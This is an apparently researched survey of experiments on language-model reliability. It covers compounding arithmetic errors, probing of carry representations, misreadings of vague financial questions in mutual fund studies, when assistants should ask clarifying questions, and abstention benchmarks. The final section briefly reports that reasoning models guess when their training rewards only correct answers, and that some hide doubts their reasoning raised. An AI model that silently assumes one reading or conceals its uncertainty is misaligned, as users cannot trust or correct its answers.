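Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other errors. A sum with n borderline columns then comes out right with probability

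(1 − p)^n

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so 19 in 100 columns are borderline. With a carry from the right, the borderline pairs are instead the nine that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9, so the share stays the same. A 50-digit sum therefore has nine or ten borderline columns on average. If p is 1%, about 91% of 50-digit sums and 83% of 100-digit sums come out right. If p is 5%, the figures are about 61% and 38%.

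To test whether carry errors are independent, Bie and colleagues used sums that were typically about 75 digits long and had exactly 15 borderline columns. They set p, the chance of an error at each borderline column, to match each model's error rate and recorded where the first carry error occurred. If errors are independent, the first one falls at the k-th borderline column with probability p(1 − p)^(k−1). The actual errors often followed this pattern closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than expected at the last borderline column. The test covers sums of only one difficulty and excludes other kinds of error, so it does not show that the same p holds at every length.

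Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied how accuracy changes with length and rejected the simple formula. They used about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which wrote out reasoning before answering. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes the two Gemini models. Three of the eight tasks were plain addition, binary addition, and addition with every step prescribed. The others were reversing a list, multiplying by 7,869, repeatedly multiplying and adding, listing moves in a puzzle, and choosing items from a list to get the largest sum without picking two neighbours.

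Measured accuracy tended to stay near 100% up to a certain task length and then drop quickly, whereas independent errors would have lowered it from the first items. Raju and Netrapalli explain this pattern through attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. Adding one column requires only two digits and a carry, so the other tokens should get almost no weight. In their account, these irrelevant tokens get slightly too much. The model processes every token with the same slightly wrong parameters, so the errors tend to go in the same direction and add up as the task gets longer. The output stays correct until the total error crosses a threshold, and then the model produces a wrong token.

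Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c has two parameters. One can write it as

a = P(χ²_q < q / (r c²))

Here r is a noise rate, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. The term χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables and represents the size of the accumulated error. When q is 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

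The table compares this case, with r = 0.0001, to independent errors at 0.46% per item, a rate chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length of task | Errors build up to a threshold | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | almost 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

If the threshold model is right, someone who tries a foundation model on 25 items and sees no mistakes has learned very little about how it will perform on 200.

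The fitted values of r give a sense of scale. At a length of 1/√r, the formula puts accuracy at about 60% for the tasks below. These are the lengths it implies:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list | 61 items | 66 items | 141 items |
| Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 62 moves | 34 moves | 115 moves |
| Adding binary numbers | 11 digits | 15 digits | 14 digits |
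| Multiplying by 7,869 | 7 digits | 8 digits | 11 digits |

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy rose and fell erratically as the numbers got longer. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, its accuracy fit the formula. But the fitted q was 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

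The mechanism is also uncertain because replacing c² with c in the formula fits the data about equally well overall. The version with c assumes that errors build up without pushing in the same direction. Raju and Netrapalli prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret. The experiments are good evidence for a plateau followed by a steep fall, but weaker evidence for what happens in the attention mechanism, which nobody measured directly.

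They tried a remedy suggested by their explanation, prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial so that every digit carried a label for its place. With this prompt, the length at which Flash got about 60% of multiplications right rose from about 7 digits to 16, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The labels may have sharpened the model's attention, as the theory predicts, but the new prompt also asked for more intermediate steps and careful checking, either of which could have helped.

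### Composition and the "collapse" of reasoning

Two earlier papers drew stronger conclusions from failures like these. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue that transformers do not learn to combine simple steps into a general procedure. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Too little training on multiplication could have been the reason, so they fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect at problems of the sizes in its training data but did badly on larger ones. Giving it examples with all the working written out did not fix this, and neither did training it for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000.

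Dziri and colleagues think the model matches pieces of a new problem to calculations in its training data. Some digits of a product are easy to get this way. The last digit of 347 × 586 must be 2, because 7 × 6 is 42, and the leading digits of the two numbers narrow down the first digits of the product. A model can learn these shortcuts without learning to multiply, and its wrong answers will then have some correct digits. Dziri and colleagues also argue that early mistakes carry through later steps, so accuracy can decline exponentially as problems get longer.

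*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 Apple study by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, used puzzles of adjustable size to test models that write out long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 disks need at least 1,023.

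On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

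Raju and Netrapalli removed the planning from the puzzle. They gave the model a rule that determined every move, and labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. The model only had to list the first c moves. Accuracy still collapsed, following the same curve as for reversing a list. Many small errors in carrying out a known procedure can therefore reduce accuracy to zero, so such a fall is not enough to show that reasoning has failed. In a similar reply to Dziri and colleagues, they argue that the repeated multiply-and-add task is a plain case of composition, and that all three models followed the curve there too. They add that transformers can provably compute more functions when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer at once.

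*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also objects to using the number of moves as a measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to work out, while a shorter puzzle may require search. In a preliminary test, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were very accurate at writing programs to solve the puzzle with 15 disks. They used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the solution has at least 32,767 moves. This is good evidence that the models had access to the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may simply have recalled it.

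These replies do not account for some of the original evidence. A build-up of noise does not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. A smooth curve for a 2025 model does not show that the fine-tuned GPT-3 had learned to multiply numbers of any length, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's erratic addition suggests that even a much stronger model lacked one consistent method. The claim that these models had no fully dependable procedure is well supported, though "collapse of reasoning" is an overstatement.

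### What researchers find inside the models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined how language models do arithmetic and found overlapping rules of thumb rather than a single method. One neuron may make answers within a certain range more probable, and another may do the same for answers with a certain pattern of digits. Each rule is unreliable, but together they usually make the right answer the most probable. The study mostly used Llama models and short problems that the model answered in one step.

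In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how the small model Qwen3-4B represents carries when it adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it must estimate each carry before it has written the digits that produce it. Their evidence suggests that the model holds the carry as a continuous quantity and then effectively rounds it down.

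In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the "carry potential" for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model's estimate of the carry potential includes random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. This noise would almost never change the carry at 1.51, but at 1.98 it would push the estimate past 2 about a third of the time. In 10,000 problems, errors did cluster where the carry potential was near a whole number. The borderline columns in *AI-rithmetic* are the same phenomenon, since a column that adds up to 9 or 10 gives a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

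The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, often held more accurate information than its answer. Wen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the column sum and the carry potential from these activations. Using the readings to correct inconsistent digits raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. Most of the errors came from the carry. In a version of the method that started from 86.7%, supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, compared with 90.5% for the true column sum.

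Reading a carry from a model does not prove that the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) also read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but changing them rarely changed the answer as expected. On 64 test pairs, one method produced the expected answer at most 12.5% of the time, and another never did. Wen and colleagues flipped digits by shifting the activations in Qwen3-4B, but they did this at the last layer, just before the output, and in one representative set of cases.

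Dalton also compared versions of Olmo from successive stages of post-training. Carry information was about as readable inside the model before reinforcement learning as after it, but the written working became more useful. Every version was more accurate when it continued from the final version's written working. This is consistent with the better results of models that reason at length, and suggests that much of the gain comes from what they write down.

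In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplications to five small models and found that the noisy-carry formula predicted the errors worse than a flat line. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. It might write 4 instead of 8, but seldom 7. Similarly sized Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, so a check designed around one model's typical errors may miss another's. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so a user who checked that the answer was about the right size would accept most of them.

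These errors come more from calculation than from misreading the question. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gave models numbers as text, images and audio. The models identified the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even where their multiplication was much less accurate.

Miscalculation comes partly from how models are trained. The University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models with 2 to 12 layers that, after standard training, solved less than 1% of four-digit multiplications correctly because they did not learn to store intermediate results and retrieve them later. A second article from the University of Chicago reports that one addition to the training raised the two-layer model's accuracy to 99%.

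In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) made an even simpler change by putting a space between digits. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply four-digit numbers without showing any working. Accuracy rose from 1% in a single run without spaces to 89% in the best of three runs with them. The researchers think the space gives the model a free position in which to work out the next digit.

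Inside the successful model, the carry appeared as an angle on a ring. When the team replaced the activations at one position where it appeared with those from a problem with a different carry, the digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. The remaining errors were almost always off by one. With written working, the model reached 100%.

Satariyan and colleagues see no conflict between their result and the rules of thumb found in large pretrained models, which never had to learn a systematic carry. Their result and the Chicago one show that a transformer can learn to handle carries, but they do not resolve Dziri and colleagues' main objection, because the test numbers had no more digits than the training numbers.

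### Results on newer models

The main tests in *AI-rithmetic* and *A Model of Errors in Transformers* used models from 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy figures do not apply to the leading models of December 2026. Results on newer models are fewer and less systematic.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three more recent model families on basic operations with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The table shows accuracy on numbers of the benchmark's usual length and on longer numbers.

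| Model | Ordinary lengths | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Extended reasoning removed nearly all of Gemini 3's drop in performance on longer numbers, but it used 21 times as many tokens and made the model somewhat worse on numbers of ordinary length. Users may therefore get very different results depending on the reasoning setting, which the name "Gemini 3" doesn't specify.

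Other results suggest that the strongest models have since improved. In *LLM Mental Math*, the GitHub user sanand0 (2025) asked models to multiply seven pairs of numbers, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the earlier marking used a rounded value as the correct answer, so the comparison is imperfect. Seven problems are also far too few to reveal an error rate of 1%.

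*LastWords* (2026) tested number names in invented languages, another narrow task with a fixed rule. Claude Opus 4.8 made practically no mistakes, and its few apparent errors came from a bug in the test. These results suggest that an arithmetic failure from 2025 may not occur in current models. They don't show where those models' accuracy begins to fall, which would require the long, varied series of problems that Bie and colleagues used.

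### Tools, proof checkers and everyday work

Few people need an assistant to add two 75-digit numbers, so an error rate on random digits is a poor estimate of how often an assistant will get a household budget wrong. The tests are more informative about long, repetitive work, such as copying a table or applying the same rule to every row of a spreadsheet. If accuracy there also stays high and then drops, a check on the first twenty rows would miss the drop. Raju and Netrapalli leave open whether their formula extends to such work, since they studied only tasks with a small set of possible tokens and one exact answer.

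For calculations that matter, Ni recommends having the model write code, running it and checking that the equation is right. Writing and running code nearly eliminates arithmetic errors, except when the model doesn't use the tool or miscopies its result, as Bie and colleagues saw. The equation still needs checking because code can calculate the wrong formula without making any arithmetic errors.

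A model can also calculate correctly but fail to notice that a problem is faulty. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a mechanics problem whose valid version Claude Opus 5 solved 18 times in each of three conditions. In at least two of those conditions, the model also accepted a flawed version eight or nine times.

Proof checkers help explain how models that make arithmetic mistakes can also do research mathematics. Bolton and colleagues note that language models have helped settle open problems, including some of Paul Erdős's conjectures, but are still unreliable at arithmetic without tools. In computer-checked mathematics, the model writes a proof in a formal language and a separate program checks every step. If a step fails, the model can try again.

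Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. Without checking, about one attempt in 23,000 would produce a correct proof. If a checker catches each wrong step immediately and the model tries that step again, it needs about 1,010 tries in total to finish the proof. Real proofs are harder, because a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion, but the example shows why a model with a modest error rate can still produce a long, fully correct result if each step is checked. A model that adds two 50-digit numbers without tools has no such checker, so its first wrong carry ends up in the answer.

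Most everyday requests have no equivalent of a proof checker. Even in mathematics, the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written, and a person has to make sure it is the theorem they wanted.

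## Experiments on misinterpretation: correct figures for the wrong question

HDFC Flexi Cap, an Indian mutual fund, comes in two plans that hold the same investments but charge different fees. The Regular plan's fees include a commission for the distributor who sells it, and the Direct plan's do not. Over the three years to September 2026, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million. If a user asks for the fund's returns without saying which plan she holds, an assistant that replies "14.72%" may be giving her the correct figure for a plan she does not own.

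Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, call this kind of error "frame collapse". The model answers one reading of an underspecified question without checking that it is the right one or telling the user. Misreadings are harder to study than arithmetic errors, because a researcher needs the right answer to every question the user might have meant. Yadav and colleagues chose Indian mutual funds because the law and the fund industry define the plans and tax rules precisely and the prices are public, so the team could compute an answer for each reading.

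### One vaguely labelled figure

The team wrote 22 questions about funds, each in one precise and two vague wordings, and put them to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B. In one condition, a lookup tool returned a single record with a vague field name. In another, it returned all candidate figures, clearly labelled. For 14 of the questions, the figure in the single record was not the one the user wanted. On those questions, the models gave 96 wrong answers out of 126 with the single record and 7 out of 126 with the labelled set.

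One question was about the net inflow into equity funds, meaning the money people invested minus the money they withdrew. The tool returned a field called "growth" with the value 84,955, which was the month's change in the funds' total assets. Total assets also rise when share prices rise. GPT-4.1 gave the net inflow as 84,955 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), 2.9 times the actual figure of 29,329 crore.

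Yadav and colleagues use "mislabel" for a false statement that contains a genuine figure. They use "silent reading" for an answer that is true under another interpretation of the question but does not mention that interpretation. A mislabel can reverse a conclusion. When the question was whether large funds had beaten India's Nifty 50 index, all nine answers said yes, because the record gave the index's return as 7.6% and the funds had returned 8.2%. But the 7.6% left out dividends, which the regulator requires such comparisons to include. With dividends, the index had returned 8.9%, more than the funds.

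The errors were partly understandable, because the prompt told the models to use any data provided, and it is reasonable to presume that a lookup tool has returned what the user asked for. However, removing the instruction did not reduce mislabels. The error counts are probably somewhat high, because an answer that correctly described the figure but did not mention the alternative counted as wrong.

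The single record had a vague field name and also lacked the right figure. To separate these two problems, the team gave three small models single records with accurate names. Mislabels fell from 42 to 10 out of 54 when the new name showed that the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method. They barely fell, from 59 to 57 out of 72, when the record held a figure closely related to the requested one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow. The overall effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the results only tentatively suggest that better labels are not enough when two measures sound alike.

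The team repeated the main test on five more models. Four of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, each gave 99 to 113 wrong answers out of 126. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave 38 wrong answers, and in most other cases it pointed out the problem or asked the user a question. It still mislabelled the figure in 10 of its 42 answers to precisely worded questions.

### Column order and default investors

The second study gave models the information they had lacked in the first. Eleven current models received real price records for ten funds, with the Direct and Regular plans in labelled columns, and answered questions that often did not specify the plan. Most models listed both plans. In every answer that the team could score reliably, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol pointed out what the user had not specified.

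The order of the table's columns affected which plan the model gave first. In 130 of the 145 answers that gave both plans, the model began with the plan in the first column. When the team swapped the columns, the plan given first changed in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a much milder fault than a mislabel, because the user can see both figures and their labels. It would matter if people act on the first figure they read, which the study did not test. The order also affected how one model described the plans. Grok 4.7 called the Regular plan "the standard plan" in 8 of the 10 answers that put it first, but never when it came second.

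Some questions also left open how the user had invested. A person who invests every month earns a different return from one who invests a single sum at the start. One question came from someone who had "been investing" since 2021, which suggests regular payments. Even so, all 81 scored answers that chose a method without telling the user assumed a single sum.

A third study added facts about the investor. In one of its two cases, a customer asks how much will reach her bank account if she sells her debt fund holding. She lives outside India, so the fund must withhold tax on her gain, and she will receive 536,350 rupees. An assistant that assumes she is a resident will answer 552,835. This is an error of missing context, like the unmentioned exit charge on the invented £2,900 sale.

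When residency was removed from the customer's profile, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the figure for a resident in all 20 runs and never mentioned that residency was missing. Even after residency was restored to the profile, the model seldom looked it up. It did so in only 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description mentioned residency, but in 10 of 10 when residency was a required input or a required checklist item.

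When given a checklist, GPT-4.1 retrieved the decisive fact in all 10 runs but still answered incorrectly every time. In the non-resident case, it quoted the amount before tax, although it could state the 30% withholding rate when asked. In the other case, it applied a tax rule that India had replaced in July 2024, after the model's training data ended. Supplying the current rule as text fixed that error in all 5 runs.

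Yadav and colleagues chose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 for this study because both had failed in earlier trials, so these counts show how the failure happens but not how common it is. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the facts unprompted and answered correctly in all 20 runs. The profile contained the fact in those runs, so the results do not show what either model would do without it.

### Why a check against the source passes these answers

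A common safeguard against made-up facts is to compare an assistant's answer with the documents or data it used. This catches a return of 19% that appears nowhere in the records, but it misses 14.72%, which the records list for the right fund, because it doesn't check whether the figure answers the question asked. In early trials by Yadav and colleagues, a simple check that every quoted percentage appeared in the tool's output passed 31 of 35 misleading answers given to people who invested monthly.

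The team also had GPT-6.1 Sol judge 162 answers from the first study, all based on one vague record. Of these, 96 were wrong, including 44 mislabels, and 61 were acceptable. The team varied whether they told the judge which reading the user intended and whether they showed it the data. In some conditions, they also gave it a data dictionary, which briefly describes what each field measures.

| Judge knew the intended reading | Judge saw | Mislabels identified (of 44) | Wrong answers passed (of 96) | Acceptable answers rejected (of 61) |
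|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Question only | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| Yes | Question and data | 17 | 43 | 15 |
| Yes | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 0 | 23 |
| No | Question and data | 23 | 53 | 15 |
| No | Question, data and dictionary | 40 | 42 | 17 |

Giving the judge the raw data did not help much, and it passed more wrong answers with the data than without. A judge that sees "growth: 84955" can confirm the number but has no more information than the first model about what "growth" means. When given the dictionary, the judge identified 40 of the 44 mislabels.

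The last row is closest to real use, because a deployed judge does not know what the user meant. In that row, the judge still caught the mislabels but passed 42 wrong answers, all of which assumed one reading of a vague question without saying so. These passes are hard to fault, because "14.72%" does answer the question as the user typed it. A judge could object only if it required answers to state their interpretation, and Yadav and colleagues did not test such a rule. A developer who used the dictionary judge to block answers would also block more than a quarter of the acceptable ones.

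The team also tried to prevent the errors with a prompt that made the small model gpt-oss-20b state what the question asked for and what each field measured before answering. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions back to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to 0. Even with fully labelled data, where it had no need to ask, the model asked in 21 of 53 cases. The team estimated that the prompt is the best policy only if a needless question is between about half as bad for the user as a wrong answer and about equally bad. If a needless question is less bad than that, the assistant should always ask, and if it is worse, the prompt should be left out.

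AI models did nearly all of the marking in these studies. A person with financial training marked 50 of the first study's answers without seeing the AI's verdicts, and agreed closely with the AI on which were wrong. Different AI markers disagreed more about which wrong answers were mislabels and which were silent readings. The researchers work at TIFIN, a financial technology firm, and recommend controls for financial assistants, so they may have a commercial interest in the subject. The central result depends little on fine judgements, however, because the gap between 96 and 7 wrong answers is very large.

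### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Models may choose one reading of a question without saying so because they do not notice the ambiguity. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this explanation with 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. Su and Cardie gave ten models each question twice, once to answer and once to judge whether it was ambiguous.

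Most models called 60–80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. When they had to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification only 0.2–4.9% of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not act on it, perhaps because training rewards direct answers.

Their results for the clear questions weaken that conclusion. The table shows six of the ten models, working without any retrieved documents.

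| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous almost as often as ambiguous ones, so its judgements barely distinguished the two. GPT-4.1 did better, but it still judged about half of the clear questions ambiguous, which is too many to say it knew which ones needed clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but did so slightly more on clear questions (5.4%) than on ambiguous ones.

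The gap between judging and asking remains for the better models, and retrieved documents widened it. With relevant Wikipedia passages in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Similarly, a model in the fund studies that had one usable figure tended to use it. The models in this test are old as of December 2026, and the prompt asked them to answer, which discourages questions. GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour in the fund studies suggests that at least some newer models ask more readily.

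### The pull of the literal reading

People also leave things unsaid because the listener shares their customs. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, all written by native speakers. In one Punjabi item, someone arrives late and their aunt says that the VIP has come, so the programme can begin. All five models tested misread this as a warm welcome. In a Hindi item, a woman politely refuses an invitation by saying "Let's see, I'll try", but models predicted that she meant to come.

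The multiple-choice items had four options, including a wrong one that took the words literally. The models picked the literal option in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with the one third expected if their errors were random. In a separate task, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. When the right answer was "contradicts", they said "follows" 53.8% of the time, often because the second sentence would follow from a literal reading of the first.

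The one-third baseline makes the finding look a little stronger than it is, because a literal option repeats the wording of the item and may attract a model that is merely matching words. But matching words is also a way of misreading people, and the result would be the same for the user. All five models have open weights, and the strongest, Gemma-4-31B, chose correctly about 86% of the time, so the test is weak evidence about the leading closed models. The models were also tested on the languages in Latin letters, as people often type them, and did somewhat better overall in the native scripts (76.5% against 70.6%).

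Together with the fund studies, this suggests that a model tends to adopt the most obvious reading of the text it is given, whether that comes from a field name or the dictionary meaning of a phrase. A developer can therefore look for likely misreadings in advance by asking what a very literal reader with only that text would conclude.

### When to ask and when to answer

Asking is not always the best response to an ambiguous request. A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the assistant's preferred reading is right with probability p, a wrong reading costs the user L, and replying to a question costs her c. If she cannot correct the answer afterwards, asking is worthwhile only when

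c < (1 − p)L

If an immediate answer has a probability p = 0.8 of being right, and a wrong answer is 20 times as bad for the user as being asked a question, the expected loss from answering at once is 0.2 × 20 = 4 questions, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct a wrong answer as easily as she can reply to a question, the expected loss falls to 0.2 questions, because she has to write a correction only one time in five, and the assistant should answer at once.

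*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison for each request. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and estimates how much that reply would improve the answer. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more reasoning effort did not have the same benefit. At higher effort settings, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very little clarification.

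These tests used simulated users designed to object whenever an answer missed their meaning. A real investor in the Regular plan has no reason to object to "14.72%", because she can't tell from the reply that the figure is for the Direct plan. In the example above, answering first is the better choice only if the user notices at least four out of five misreadings.

This is the best argument for stating which interpretation the answer uses. "The Direct plan returned 14.72% a year" is a few words longer, but it lets the user spot the mistake. Yadav and colleagues recommend that the assistant first use what it knows about the investor. Failing that, it should say which basis it used and name the important alternatives, and it should ask only if it has no basis for an answer. They did not test whether labelled answers lead users to notice misreadings. thezvi reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec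 2.0* that OpenAI's guidelines for its models similarly include "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

Stating an assumption works less well when the assistant acts before the user can read it. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) finds that in long tasks, asking about the goal helps only during about the first tenth of the work.

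The evidence that users find questions annoying, the other argument for answering at once, is weaker than one might expect. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) reviews earlier research on search engines, including a study in which people had a better experience with clarifying questions even when the results did not improve. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat. Those whose assistant asked two questions first rated their satisfaction at 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others, and only 17% found the questions an effort. But there were only two questions, and the researchers had selected them for their usefulness.

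The quality of the questions also matters. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to describe a picture so that an AI system could recreate it. An assistant asked them questions until they chose to stop, after a median of three answers. The team compared a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a version trained to ask about details that simulated users had left out. With the trained version, people answered fewer questions (an average of 2.81 versus 4.90), spent less time and got pictures modestly closer to the original, though the questions were about 21 words longer.

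Asking clarifying questions can also make people more likely to accept a faulty answer, an effect that satisfaction ratings don't measure. Zheng and colleagues planted a mistake in two of the three answers each person received. In one scenario, the user needs a smart lock within a week and tells the assistant that she wants to fit it herself. The faulty answer recommends a lock she can fit herself, but it takes two weeks to arrive. People accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged if the assistant had asked questions first, and 39% if it had not. Those who had been asked questions also spent less time reading, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. They accepted 60% of the faulty answers when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it did not.

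So a clarifying question can prevent one misreading but make the user less likely to notice another error. The answers in this experiment were tailored to what people had said, so it is unclear whether the exchange or the tailored answer made them less careful. Either way, an assistant that asks about the plan should still check its own figure afterwards, because the user may not check it.

### Constructed ambiguities and real requests

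Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that researchers designed to be ambiguous, which makes causal claims possible. For example, Yadav and colleagues swapped two columns, kept everything else the same and saw the leading plan change. Researchers can't make such controlled changes with logs of real conversations, which also seldom record what the user meant.

The same design means the experiment can't show how often misreadings happen, because the 96 wrong answers out of 126 come from cases in which the researchers made sure the only available figure was the wrong one. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) also uses selected cases. The team wrote 173 questions about company accounts that can be read in more than one way. The answer to "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", for example, was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its main segment.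 Five models that the team tested on the full set answered more than 90% of the questions correctly when they were given the intended reading. When they had to find it out by asking a simulated user yes-or-no questions, the best model answered 28.9% correctly.

That gap is good evidence that the models knew enough to answer but failed to find out what the user wanted. Forcing them to ask four questions made matters worse, with GPT-5's score falling from 20.2% to 1.5%. But the team had discarded any question for which an AI model reached the intended answer without help in two or more of ten attempts, so low scores for guessing are built into the test. In the Meta example, the supposed default reading is the segment, and the intended one is the company's total, which many people would have assumed anyway. An assistant that guesses the usual meaning may do much better with ordinary users than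 it does on this test.

The questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* are closer to real use because they come from Google searches. But annotators decided which questions were ambiguous, and the people searching may have had an obvious meaning in mind. To measure how often assistants misread requests, researchers would need to collect a representative sample of real requests, ask the users what they meant, and give the assistant the information it has in practice. For example, a bank's assistant may have access to the customer's account, which shows whether she holds the Direct or the Regular plan. Her question about the fund's return then has only one right answer.

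## Experiments on missing context: unanswerable questions and incomplete instructions

There are three reasons an assistant might lack a fact it needs, and each calls for a different response. If the investor asks what her fund will be worth next March, the assistant should tell her that nobody knows. If she asks how much money she will receive but doesn't mention the exit charge, the assistant should ask her for it or look up the fund company's figure. If she has uploaded the fund's terms and the charge is on page 40, the assistant only needs to find it there and use it.

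### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of whether models decline to answer, *AbstentionBench*. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or concern events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary fact or leave the user's meaning unclear. The benchmark therefore includes both questions nobody can answer and questions the user could easily complete, such as one from a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs.

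The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Pointing out the problem or expressing uncertainty counted as abstaining. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical cases. Larger models did no better, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall.

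Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts, although such models train most on mathematics. When one of the models was allowed to reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often, and on one dataset less often. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer omitted. Reasoning models probably abstain less because their training rewards only correct final answers, which favours guessing for the same reason that accuracy-only tests do.

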